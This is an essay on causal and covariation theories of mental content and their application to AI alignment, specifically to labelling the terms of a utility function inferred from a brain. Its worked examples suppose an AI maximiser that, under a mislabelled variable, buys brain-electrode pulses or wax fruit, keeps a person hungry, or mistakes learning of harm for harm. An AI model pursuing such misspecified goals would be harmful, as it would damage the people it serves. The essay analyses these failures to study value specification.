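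Millikan's theory gives function the larger role, because it determines a state's content by what made the response to that state useful. The child holds out her hand when "X" fires because dogs are friendly to her. Holding out her hand to a hologram that produced the same image would bring her nothing, whereas a friendly dog that produced an unusual image would benefit her as much as any other. The benefit depends on the dog rather than the image, so "X" means *dog*.

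The same test can give the wrong answer when the function comes from learning. Suppose another child learned to look out for dogs only because she enjoys the sight of them. Holograms would have rewarded her just as well, so the benefit depends on the image, and by this test "X" means *doggy image*. But she may take a hologram for an animal and be disappointed when her hand goes through it.

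## Terms whose referents cause nothing

Dogs cause thoughts about dogs, but many thoughts are about things that seem unable to cause them, such as numbers, unicorns, next year's weather and justice. Esfandyari (2024), in *Causal Theories of Content in the Philosophy of Mind*, lists logical concepts, things that do not exist, systematic errors and beliefs about the future among the main cases where both Dretske's theory and Fodor's fail. A causal theorist can limit the theory to some contents, appeal to laws about things that do not exist, build the difficult term out of easier ones, or say that its content comes from its role in reasoning.

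### Logic and arithmetic

Addition and negation are abstract, so they cannot cause anything. A statistical relation cannot replace the causal one, because seven plus five is twelve on every occasion. Under Dretske's definition, a signal carries only information that was not already certain, so no signal carries the information that seven plus five is twelve. The mutual information between "X" and a condition that is certain to hold is also zero, because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the condition.

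Small numbers are a partial exception, since three cups on a table can cause a symbol for three. But nobody can tell by looking that a group contains exactly 7,000,003 things, and no group of cups is an instance of addition.

Causal theorists usually concede that their theories do not cover terms whose referents cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all claimed only to give sufficient conditions for content. This restriction is reasonable for abstract objects, since they cause nothing, but it means the theorist needs a second theory to explain the content of terms for them.

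The usual candidate for what gives such a term its meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, a symbol "#" means *and* if a person who accepts "P # Q" is ready to infer P and to infer Q, and infers "P # Q" from the two together. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, points out that when we calculate, we think about numbers by manipulating symbols that do not resemble them. Perhaps "+" likewise means addition because the way a person manipulates it matches addition.

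But no one's manipulations match addition perfectly. Suppose a woman adds short numbers correctly but always loses track when they have more than eight digits. Her use of "+" exactly matches a function that agrees with addition for short numbers and differs from it for long ones. A theorist who says that she means addition and makes mistakes needs a reason to prefer the simpler function, just as the theorist needed a reason to prefer *dog* to *dog or fox in poor light*. Saul Kripke made a problem of this kind famous in 1982. Appealing to what she would do with unlimited memory and attention brings back Stampe's difficulty about which conditions are normal.

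The theorist must also say which terms get their content from their role. The rule cannot be "those that stand for abstract things", because that assumes we already know what the terms stand for. A rule that turns to a term's role only when the causal theory gives it no content may also fail. The term "+" has causes, including plus signs on paper, so the causal theory might imply that it means *plus sign*.

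### Unicorns and the planet Vulcan

If there were unicorns, they would be animals and could cause thoughts, so they can't be excused as abstract, the way addition was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ad hoc to set them aside merely because the theory is meant to give only sufficient conditions.

Fodor's laws seem to handle these terms better. Because they connect properties, it might be a law that unicorns cause "unicorn" even though there are none. (The 1990 version of his theory ruled this out.) But for "unicorn" to mean unicorn, the other laws about what causes the term must depend on this one. If someone knows unicorns only from pictures, the pictures must cause her "unicorn" only because unicorns would. We could test this by supposing that unicorns, if there were any, would look nothing like the pictures. Everything that actually exists would stay the same, and the pictures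 would still cause "unicorn". So their effect doesn't seem to depend on the law about unicorns.

Fodor could reply that an animal that looked nothing like the pictures would not be a unicorn, because a unicorn is by definition a horse with a horn. But if "unicorn" has a definition, we can get its content from the definition and do not need the law.

The law also fails for individuals. In the nineteenth century, some astronomers thought that a planet they called Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. No law of this kind connects a symbol to one particular planet, whether or not that planet exists.

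Both "unicorn" and "Vulcan" can be handled by building the term out of simpler ones. "Unicorn" could combine symbols for horses, horns and the relation of having, each of which gets its content from things the person has met. "Vulcan" could abbreviate "the planet inside Mercury's orbit that disturbs it". Neither term then requires contact with a unicorn or with Vulcan. The thought that Vulcan exists is also false rather than meaningless, as it should be.

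This is probably the best of the responses to empty terms, though it has problems. Fodor would be reluctant to use it widely, because he thought few everyday concepts had definitions. Definitions also differ between people. One astronomer might have believed that Vulcan caused the disturbance, and another that it was too small to do so. They seem to disagree about one planet, but if each astronomer's description gives his symbol its content, they are thinking of different ones. Finally, a description needs words such as "the" and "that", whose content presumably comes from their role in reasoning. Some philosophers have hoped to carry the analysis down to sense data, where covariation would be most secure.

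### The future and the unfamiliar

Tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's thought about it, because causes do not come after their effects. A causal theorist can still easily explain most thoughts about the future. Past rain can give "rain" its content, and "rain tomorrow" combines that symbol with one for tomorrow. Similarly, if someone wants to own a dog next year, the dog may not have been born yet, but the person wants a dog, not a particular one, and a law about dogs covers unborn dogs too.

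Thinking about a particular future thing is harder. A couple might choose a name for a daughter they have not yet conceived and want *her* to be happy. A description such as "our first daughter" can give the name content whether or not she is ever born. A theory that required her to have caused the name could not assign it any content today.

A theory based on information rather than causation allows a state to carry information about something that didn't cause it, but still has trouble explaining how the state could refer to that thing. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) describes how one thing can track another without being its effect, as migrating birds track places by responding to magnetic fields. Similarly, a drop in air pressure might cause both an ache in someone's knee and a storm the next day, so the ache carries information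 about the storm. But if the ache and the storm are connected only through the air pressure, then by the data-processing inequality the ache shares at least as much information with the pressure as with the storm. A strongest-link rule therefore would not favor the storm over the pressure. People also often expect things that never happen, and such an expectation need not indicate anything about the future.

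Some things exist now but never affect the senses in a recognisable way. *Covariance II* quotes Fodor's example of protons. A physicist thinks "proton" when a detector leaves a certain trace, but only because she knows how the detector works. Fodor admits that the connection usually depends on her inferences, but says this doesn't matter because a theory of content requires only that the correlation between protons and "proton" is reliable, however it comes about.

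### Recognition that depends on theory

Cummins (1997), in *The LOT of the Causal Theory of Mental Content*, argues that the same thing happens with dogs. "LOT" stands for *language of thought*, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. On a causal theory, having a basic symbol for dogs requires some mechanism for detecting dogs.
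2. A brain is finite, so it has room for only finitely many such mechanisms and basic symbols. Yet there is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. The symbols must therefore combine, which is to say that there must be a language of thought.
3. Detecting a dog requires a theory of dogs, including the knowledge that they have fur, tails and four legs.
4. That knowledge requires symbols for fur, tails, legs and four.

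So a brain must already have other mental symbols before it can acquire one for dogs. The symbols for fur and tails raise the same problem, since detecting a tail also takes some knowledge.

Fodor's reply about protons shows only that a theory can state its condition without mentioning such knowledge. *Covariance II* makes the underlying objection that the causal theorist explains representation by covariation, while the computational psychology that Fodor accepts explains the covariation by representation. Each explanation might be acceptable alone, but together they do not explain how the first symbol got its content.

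A causal theorist could deny that all recognition requires knowledge in the form of symbols. A child's brain might come to respond to dogs through gradual changes in the connections between its cells, without any cell or group of cells that stood for tails. The objection then depends on whether those connections are representations. Cummins notes that connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, may count the strengths of the connections as mental representations, which would make the causal account circular again. But counting them this way seems optional, since we can explain how a lock responds only to keys of the right shape without saying that it knows what keys are like.

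This way out is not available for protons, because a physicist relies on a theory, and a theory can be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that it left anything that burned, so their thoughts that phlogiston was escaping correlated very reliably with burning. If that correlation gave the thoughts their content, they were about burning and were true. But they were false, because there is no phlogiston.

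### Always caused and always wrong

Mendelovici calls this kind of error *reliable misrepresentation*, by analogy with an examination that gives each candidate much the same score every time but does not measure what it is supposed to. The main example is colour. Some philosophers think nothing is coloured in the way it looks. On their view, a tomato's surface reflects some wavelengths more than others but does not have the simple red quality we seem to see on it. If they are right, the experience of red always occurs in response to the same kinds of surface and is always mistaken.

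Mendelovici claims only that a theory of content should allow that colour experience could be reliably mistaken, not that it is. Causal theories explain a mistake about a fox seen at dusk as a departure from the circumstances that fix content, but reliable errors need not involve any such departure. Someone who always sees her car as red can use that apparent colour to find it in a car park, whether or not anything is red. On Millikan's theory, the state that helps her do this would represent the kind of surface that made such states useful to her ancestors, so it would be correct.

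The result is the same on Fodor's theory. If nothing is red, surfaces cause the experience in the actual world but redness does not, so the surfaces' effect does not depend on an effect of redness. Fodor could appeal to a law about redness that has no instances, as with unicorns. But the link between surfaces and the experience is already very strong, and Mendelovici sees no reason to think its strength depends on a link with redness that has never had an instance.

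Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that Millikan's theory allows for more error than this suggests. Hairs at a cockroach's rear respond to moving air and trigger an escape. Most of these alarms are probably false, but on Millikan's theory they still mean that a predator is near. A toad raised in a laboratory, where it sees only pellets, might be wrong all its life. The theory rules out only a state that is always false even though what causes it also explains why it evolved. Artiga says this is no objection, since the theory *is* the claim that a state represents whatever explains its selection.

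Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts the point about false alarms and now requires that every application of the state be false. An unacceptable consequence does not become acceptable because it follows directly from a theory, and Mendelovici gives two reasons for thinking this one unacceptable. The first concerns explanation. People find some objects heavy and may infer that these would be just as hard to lift on the moon. A natural explanation is that they perceive heaviness as belonging to the object alone, although they respond to a relation between the object and the Earth.

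Alternatively, the perception may correctly represent how hard the object is to lift here, and the mistake may lie in a further belief that it is equally hard to lift everywhere. A causal theorist can accept this explanation, so the case of heaviness is not decisive.

Mendelovici's other reason is that causal theories make it too easy to prove that things exist. Someone could notice that she has experiences of red, observe that they are useful in the ordinary way, and conclude from the theory that there are, or once were, red things, without examining anything that looks red. Artiga answers that science is needed to discover what her experiences are about. If science found that they had never tracked anything, they would represent nothing, and so would not be false.

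This answer is hard to accept. If experiences of red represent nothing, and we have no other way to think about red, then nobody can even think that red does not exist. Mendelovici adds that we have some idea of what our thoughts are about before we have a theory of content. Otherwise the disjunction problem would not be a problem, since a theorist could simply say that "X" means *dog or fox*. This reply is strong because every test of a causal theory relies on such judgements, but it does not show that the judgements are always right. For example, we may know that we are thinking about red without knowing whether red is a simple quality or a way of reflecting light.

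### "Good" and "just"

Mendelovici mentions right and wrong as another possible case. If nothing is really wrong, people who judge murder to be wrong make the same mistake every time. On a causal theory, their symbol for wrongness would probably mean whatever feature of murders and thefts triggers it, so the judgement would be true.

Some philosophers welcome this result. The best-known causal account of moral reference is Richard Boyd's, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). For Boyd, "good" refers to the property that *causally regulates* our use of the word. Roughly, this is the property that our statements about goodness tend to describe more accurately over time, through experience, argument and the correction of mistakes. Boyd thinks this property is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as the needs for friendship and control over one's own life, together with whatever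 makes these things tend to support one another.

Boyd's account allows for widespread error. People who called slavery "just" could still have been referring to justice if slavery lacked the property that regulated their use of the word over the long run. The account also avoids G. E. Moore's 1903 objection to defining "good" in simpler terms, because Boyd offers no definition. Moore argued that for any proposed definition, such as "pleasant", one can still sensibly ask whether what is pleasant is good. But people once sensibly wondered whether water was H₂O, and goodness could likewise turn out to be a natural property that nobody can discover by thinking about the word.

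Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They imagine a planet much like ours, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to assess actions and usually do what they judge to be right. Suppose the property that regulates these words on Earth concerns the consequences of actions, while the one on Moral Twin Earth concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. The difference arises because the people there are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are.

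Suppose someone can spare five strangers a painful illness only by breaking a promise. An Earthling says breaking it would be right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it would be wrong. On Boyd's account, they are talking about different properties and both may be correct. That verdict seemed right in Putnam's story about water, but it seems wrong here because the two speakers seem to disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not fix what moral terms mean.

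The argument does not depend on the details of Boyd's theory. On Dretske's second theory, "good" might have acquired different functions on the two planets because people learned to use it under different rewards. On Millikan's theory, it might have served different needs as the two populations evolved. In either case the two symbols would differ in content, and the disagreement would disappear.

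A defender of the causal account can deny that disagreement requires a shared meaning. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people often dispute how a word should be used, as when two people who know exactly how spicy a dish is argue about whether to call it "spicy". The Earthling and the visitor might likewise be arguing about which property should guide what people do. This may well describe part of their dispute, but both would probably insist that they were arguing about the promise. Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that competent speakers have no special insight into what the words of an imaginary community mean, so our reaction to the story is weak evidence. That objection has some force, but the story also relies on our view of what we ourselves would be doing if we argued with such people, and we surely know something about that.

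The two planets share the role of "right" in choosing, praising and blaming, so perhaps the word's content comes from that role, as with "+". This explains why the Earthling and the visitor disagree. But the role of "right" leaves open whether to break the promise, whereas the role of "+" comes close to determining the answer to a sum. A theorist who relies on this role must either find something else to settle which actions are right or accept, as many philosophers do, that the word does not stand for a condition in the world.

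## Labelling the terms of an inferred utility function by covariation

If a programmer built a theory of content into an AI that acted on people's preferences, the theory's errors would change what the AI did. June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, written mostly as computer code, would use a theory of content in this way. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The model describes physical states and how each leads to the next, without mentioning beliefs, desires or things like dogs. Ku wants to use this model to derive a goal for an AI that reflects what people value.

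Ku sets practical difficulties aside to turn a philosophical problem into an engineering one. The code uses the length of the shortest program that would generate some data. This length is impossible to compute in general, so Ku would approximate it. A computer could calculate everything else in principle, though not in any realistic time.

The first of the proposal's two stages finds the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, which describes the brain as holding beliefs and preferences and choosing based on them. Ku's outline from later that year, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then letting the algorithm run. Among the algorithms that pass this test, Ku looks for one that compresses the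 brain's behaviour into a short description, has coherent beliefs, chooses sensible means to its ends and explains as much of the brain as possible.

The terms of the algorithm's utility function are expressions in the brain's own code. In the second stage, Ku restates the function in terms of what those expressions refer to in the world. Ku also corrects the function by working out what the person would value after making better decisions about what to value. The restatement matters because Ku later combines the utility functions of many people, and nobody can weigh a firing pattern in one brain against a pattern in another. A commenter pointed out that the resulting compromise depends on which outcomes the model treats as the same. Ku replied that the first version takes the world's ontology, the list of what exists, as given.

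In the second stage, Ku starts from sense data that refer to their own occurrence and builds other contents from them, without using covariation. But Ku describes the work as a scaffold that could hold a different philosophical theory, and covariation is an obvious one to try.

### A recipe for labels

Suppose a brain variable V appears in the utility function. To *label* V is to say which condition in the world it stands for. With a complete causal model, we could label V as follows.

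1. List the candidate conditions, such as *there is a piece of fruit here*.
2. In the model, make a candidate hold and then make it not hold, in many different circumstances, and record how often V fires each time.
3. Repeat this for every candidate, and for every other brain variable in the utility function.
4. Choose a condition for V by a fixed rule, such as the highest success rate or the most mutual information.
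5. Put that condition in V's place in the utility function. The AI then scores a possible future by whether, or how often, the condition holds in it.

The recipe has an advantage over laboratory work because we could rerun the same moment in the model with and without the fruit. The slow drift that produced false action-value neurons would then make no difference.

The person running the recipe still has a good deal to decide. A low-level model contains particles but not fruit, so they have to define fruit in terms of particles before testing it. To "make there be fruit", they also have to choose whether to put it on the table or in a closed drawer, and whether the light is on. Philosophers' theories of content differ mainly over the rule in step 4. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who has written about the same task for AI, pays more attention to the candidates and the circumstances.

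### Symbols within a set of environments

In 2018 Armstrong proposed a criterion that he called derisively simple. Within a given set of environments, an agent's internal variable V is a symbol for a condition K if knowing V lets us predict K well. We can measure this by high mutual information between V and K, or by low H(K | V), the uncertainty about K that remains once we know V.

The reference to environments is essential. Suppose someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and its output predicts both *cat* and *black* perfectly. Armstrong says that asking which one the output stands for has no real meaning in the training environment, where every cat is black and every black thing is a cat. Only a white cat or a black dog could distinguish the two labels.

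Armstrong's other main example is a thermostat, whose internal variable depends on the current in a wire from a thermometer. In a laboratory, the variable predicts both the room's temperature and the current. If sunlight falls on the thermometer, or someone swaps the wire for another, the variable still predicts the current but not the temperature. So the current is the better label for the variable across ordinary environments. A person with good instruments who wants to get the temperature right can move the thermometer into the shade, and would be fooled only by a clever opponent. For Armstrong, this separates the person from the thermostat. When philosophers argue that a thermostat does not really have beliefs about temperature, they are pointing to environments in which its variable does not predict the temperature.

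As an account of what people mean, this leaves part of the disjunction problem unsolved, because it allows V to stand for several conditions at once wherever they occur together. That may be harmless if we only want to predict what someone will do next in familiar surroundings, but not if an AI will act on the label. An AI trying to bring about as much *black* as possible has no reason to produce cats, and will soon create an environment in which the two conditions no longer occur together. The relevant environments therefore include those the AI could bring about, not just those the person has lived in.

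### The waterfall

If the candidates can be as complicated as we like, a strong link is easy to find. Armstrong adapts an argument about waterfalls that he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A guard looks into a greenhouse for intruders, and V is the guard's belief that there is one. A nearby waterfall passes through an enormous number of states. We can list every state it is in when V fires and define K as *the waterfall is in one of the listed states*. This K matches V perfectly, although the guard has never thought about the waterfall.

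Armstrong's remedy is to penalise complicated definitions, since they match V only because of what they list. The candidates should be concepts that make sense without reference to V. This deals with the waterfall, but it is less effective against *intruder, or shop dummy, or hallucination caused by gas*, because that list is short and such dummies and hallucinations really do fool guards.

In 2019 Armstrong also warned against maximising the correlation. The method works for checking how well a brain variable matches a condition when we have already identified each in some other way. If we instead adjust the condition to fit the variable, the condition becomes a list of everything that fools the guard. Adjusting the variable to fit the condition also fails. A superintelligent AI with access to all of a person's sensory input could compute a far better estimate of the temperature than the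 person's own feeling of being hot or cold. That estimate is a function of the person's internal state, but it is not anything the person thinks. Armstrong would instead look for the part of the brain involved when someone considers the question "are you feeling hot?" and answers it.

This is a serious problem for the recipe, because step 4 chooses the condition with the strongest link, which is the kind of maximising Armstrong warns against. To follow the warning, we would have to know roughly what V stands for before testing it.

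Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, makes the label depend on the interpreter as well. Suppose someone feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single symbol for *cold* and use it to predict the temperature, even if she has no such symbol herself. Armstrong accepts this result and concludes that finding what another agent's symbols refer to is a messy empirical matter of judging what the agent knows and when to trust it. The observer's label works for prediction, but if the person's utility function gives a low score to fear and disgust, an AI that used the label *cold* would turn up the heating and do nothing about other things that might frighten her.

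### Ten pieces of fruit or a thousand pulses

A small calculation shows how much can depend on a label. Suppose the first stage shows that a woman's utility goes up by 1 for each occurrence of whatever V stands for. In tests, V fires for 95% of pieces of fruit, 90% of pieces of wax fruit and 100% of electrode pulses. The AI's budget will buy 10 pieces of fruit, 100 pieces of wax fruit or 1,000 pulses.

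| Purchase | Score if V means *fruit* | Score if V means *fruit or wax fruit* | Score if V means *whatever fires V* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 fruit | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 100 wax fruit | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 pulses | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The AI would buy something different under each label. V responds almost equally to all three things, so a small doubt about what V means is enough to change whether the AI chooses a bowl of fruit or brain surgery.

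Being nearly sure of the label does not help much. Suppose the AI gives *fruit* a probability of 90%, *fruit or wax fruit* 8% and *whatever fires V* 2%, and averages the scores using these probabilities. Fruit then scores about 10, wax fruit 9.8 and pulses 20, so the AI buys pulses. The least likely label wins because it is so cheap to satisfy. Fruit would win easily if we rescaled the scores so that the best purchase counted as 1 under every label, but then we would be deciding how much weight each possible meaning should carry, which a theory of content does not determine.

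Mutual information can give any of the three labels, depending on the tests. Take three sets of 1,000 occasions. In each set, nothing resembling fruit is present on 700 occasions, and V is inactive on those occasions. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each candidate and V.

| The other 300 occasions | *Fruit* | *Fruit or wax fruit* | *Fruit, wax fruit or pulse* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
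| 300 fruit | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200 fruit, 100 wax fruit | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 of each | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

The first row repeats the case of the black cats. With no wax fruit or electrodes around, the candidates are equally good, so if we prefer simple definitions we choose *fruit*. In the second row the same preference leads us to *fruit or wax fruit*, and in the third only the longest candidate does well. V's label therefore gets wider as we test V more thoroughly. But we have to test it on wax fruit and pulses, because the AI can buy them.

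The penalty on complexity would have to be much stronger to restore *fruit*. In the third row, recording when V fired over the 1,000 occasions takes about 612 fewer bits if we know whether the longest condition held each time than if we know only whether there was fruit. The extra words "or wax fruit or electrode pulse" take up about 250 bits as ordinary computer text.

To compare the other theories, suppose the woman learned about fruit from real fruit, with no wax fruit present. She has since mistaken wax fruit in shop windows for real fruit, in good light. She has never had an electrode in her brain.

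| Rule | Label for V | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Crude theory: whatever reliably causes V | *Whatever fires V* | Pulses |
| Stampe: causes under normal conditions | *Fruit or wax fruit* | Wax fruit |
| Dretske (1981), applied to the present | *Fruit or wax fruit* | Wax fruit |
| Dretske, applied to the time when she was learning | *Fruit*, if wax fruit she might have met does not count | Fruit |
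| Millikan: what made the response useful | *Food*, or something close to it | Fruit |
| Neander: what the senses evolved to respond to | *Thing that looks like fruit* | Wax fruit |
| Rupert: highest success rate among natural kinds | *Fruit* | Fruit |
| Fodor (1990): only actual causes count | *Fruit*, if wax fruit could lose its effect more easily than fruit | Fruit |
| Fodor (1994): possible causes count too | None | None |

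Rupert's theory gives the right answer here. Fruit has a success rate of 95% and wax fruit 90%, so the rate for *fruit or wax fruit* falls between them, below that of *fruit*. Rupert thought he had to restrict the candidates to natural kinds to exclude disjunctions. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry question this, and he does not need the restriction to exclude this disjunction. He does need it to exclude the pulses, because the recipe replaces her actual encounters, which include no pulses, with tests in which pulses succeed every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that microelectrodes are not a natural kind, which would exclude the pulses, although a neuroscientist might well have a use for a category of electric currents.

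Most of the rows that lead to real fruit depend on the woman's past, so the causal model would have to cover her childhood and, for Millikan's label, her ancestors' lives. Millikan's label leads to fruit only because the budget covers no other food. If the budget also covered cooking oil, which has far more calories for the money, the AI might fill her kitchen with oil instead.

In the last row, V gets no label because of the electrode problem. Fodor could accept that, since he meant his conditions only to be sufficient, but a programmer has to decide what the AI should do about it. If the programmer deletes the term, all three purchases score zero and the woman's liking for fruit no longer counts. If the AI stops and asks her what she meant, it has to interpret her answer, which raises the question of content again. Still, no label may be safer than a wrong one, since the AI can at least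 tell that something is missing.

### Wanting what is absent

V fires when there is fruit in front of the woman, so it behaves like a belief. Desires differ, because people often want things they do not have. Let D be a variable that fires when she wants fruit. If we run the recipe on D, we will find that it fires when she has not eaten for some hours, when the fruit bowl is empty and when she sees an advertisement. If the rule selects *low blood sugar* as the label for D, an AI that maximised her utility would keep her hungry. Eliasmith's requirement that the link be positive does not help, since D's link with hunger is positive and its link with fruit may be negative.

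The literature on causal theories says little about desire. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry say that, for simplicity, it will mostly leave out desire and hope. The omission matters more than that suggests, because desires and beliefs differ in what they have to match. Kissine explains John Searle's view of this difference in terms of *direction of fit*: when a belief is false, the mind has failed to fit the world, whereas when a desire is unsatisfied, the world has failed to fit the mind. Nobody makes a mistake by wanting fruit when there is none, so the distinction between true and false tokens doesn't help to label D.

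A causal theorist can reply that a symbol's use in perception and belief determines its label, which we can then apply to the same symbol in the utility function. On Fodor's view, thinking that there is fruit in the kitchen and wanting there to be fruit in the kitchen involve the same symbol for fruit, which plays a different role in each. This is a good reply, and it explains how someone can want a thing that has never caused a desire in her.

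However, the reply works only if the brain uses a common symbol and we can find it. The symbol also fires during desires and daydreams when there is no fruit, and these occasions would distort the statistics unless we removed them. Ku's first stage could help us find the symbol and remove these occasions, because the decision algorithm already divides the brain's states into beliefs and preferences by their role in choice, before we ask what they are about. But the dispute over action-value neurons shows how hard it can be to tell which of a cell's links the brain uses.

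Identifying the right symbol does not tell us what the woman wants to happen. She may want to eat fruit, own an orchard or paint a still life, in which case wax fruit would do. The calculation assumed that her utility counted occurrences of fruit, so an AI that followed it literally could leave ten apples to rot in a warehouse. The rest of the utility function has to specify what she wants to do with the fruit, and each of its terms needs a label too.

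It may be better to label a desire by its effects than by its causes. A commenter on Ku's work gave the example of a thermostat whose spring opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. If we know only how the spring responds to temperature, we cannot say whether the device's goal is to warm the room or to cool it, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, we might label D with whatever the woman's actions tend to bring about when D fires. This handles hunger correctly, because wanting fruit leads her to eat and not to fast. It does less well when she buys wax fruit by mistake or wants something she has no means of getting, because her actions then don't bring about what she wanted.

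### Values that depend on hidden variables

The recipe assumes that the world contains something for each term to stand for. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that some terms may have nothing to stand for. Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world is a network of variables, some of which cause others. She observes a few of these variables, such as the light that reaches her eyes. Most are *latent*, meaning that she infers them from what she observes. The things people value, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent variables.

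People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere, even if she will never find out. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when its pictures show mass graves, but they cannot object to a massacre that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people dislike learning about massacres, rather than the massacres themselves.

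The recipe could make the same mistake. A massacre in a distant country affects a person's brain only through reports of it, so her symbol for massacres shares at least as much information with the reports as with the massacres. This is the distality problem, and a wrong answer here would be disastrous. The happiness of strangers raises a related difficulty. If we make someone on another continent happier in the model, nothing changes in the first person's brain. This would count as a case where *someone is happy* held but her symbol for happiness did not fire. Over many such tests, *someone near me is happy* would score better as a label, although she may care about strangers too.

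Some latent variables in a person's model match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they were. The *pointers problem* is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth argues that if an AI uses the person's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever hers are. If it uses a better model, the variables that her values depend on may not exist in it.

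If someone wants ghosts to be happy, the natural answer is that her symbol for ghosts refers to nothing. But creaking floorboards and cold draughts trigger the symbol quite reliably, so a covariation rule that picks the strongest link will label it *draught*. The symbol might get a better meaning in one of the ways suggested for "unicorn", but there would still be no ghosts for the AI to make happy.

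Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the lack of ghosts need not be a problem if the person's beliefs and values already determine how she would react to learning of it, because the AI can rely on that reaction. It becomes a problem when she would not trust her own reaction. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, including her reasons for being honest and for not murdering her relatives. On learning the truth, she might keep these rules without the ghosts, drop every rule that the ghosts had supported, or try to work out which ones she would have accepted anyway. Her present utility function may not favour any of these options, and she would want to think hard before choosing, which no method of labelling could do for her.

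Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could not grasp this second view and wanted depression to end, while an AI modelled all the symptoms and had no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that depression was over. It should also not adopt their cruder model, since its more detailed one would help it treat them.

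Demski proposes that the AI should use estimates that, by the person's own standards, track the truth about depression. For example, someone may trust a distinguished psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can herself, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. This is still a kind of covariation, but the person judges it from within her own model, and it links the AI's estimate with what she takes to be the real condition, rather than linking a brain state with the world. Fooling her would therefore not count as success. But the AI has to know what she would count as better evidence about depression, so it must already understand much of what she thinks.

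### When a hidden variable is bound to translate

There has since been mathematical progress on when one agent's hidden variable must have a counterpart in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. If Λ is Alice's variable, this condition, called *mediation*, is

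> P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has it if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either observable alone is enough to determine it:

> H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. We can work it out from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

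Redundancy is necessary because Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once we know X₁. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of X₂. Redundancy is also sufficient. Anything we can learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information that the two share, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

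Let X₁ be how a thing looks and X₂ how it tastes, and suppose 300 of every 1,000 things look like fruit. If 3 of the 300 are wax, the look leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether something is fruit. If 100 are wax, it leaves 0.28 bits. The concept of fruit is therefore close to meeting the redundancy condition when imitations are rare, but much further from it when they are common. An AI that bought wax fruit in bulk would weaken the guarantee that its concepts matched the woman's.

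The theorem is about translation between models, which may not be enough for values. Suppose a woman attributes the creaks in her attic and the flickering of her candles to her grandmother's restless ghost. She predicts the creaks and flickering as well as the AI does, and her hidden variable meets both of the theorem's conditions. The theorem then guarantees that the AI's variable for draughts determines hers. This translation is perfect for predicting creaks, but if the AI sealed the attic, that would not help her grandmother.

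## Other ways of assigning the labels

When the researcher labelled the woman's variable V by covariation, the label was *fruit*, *fruit or wax fruit* or *whatever fires V*, depending on what V was tested on. Other writers would choose the label based on how she reasons, what shaped V, or which label makes the best sense of her as a whole.

### Building outwards from the senses

Ku's own semantics starts with sensory states that refer only to their own occurrence. When the woman sees something red and round, the resulting state means roughly that this state itself is occurring. It can't be false, even if an electrode caused it. Mistakes become possible only when her brain goes beyond its sensations.

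In Ku's view, a brain refers to outside things because of how it reasons. We could interpret V as about certain sensations, or as about *the cause of this and that sensation*. We should choose the second if it better explains how the brain works and behaves. It might do so because the brain reasons according to the axioms of Judea Pearl's causal models, which distinguish observing a variable from changing it. Suppose the woman watches someone paint a ball of wax to look like an apple. If V only summarised sensations that go together, the new look should make her expect a sweet taste. It doesn't, because she treats the look and the taste of an apple as effects of something else.

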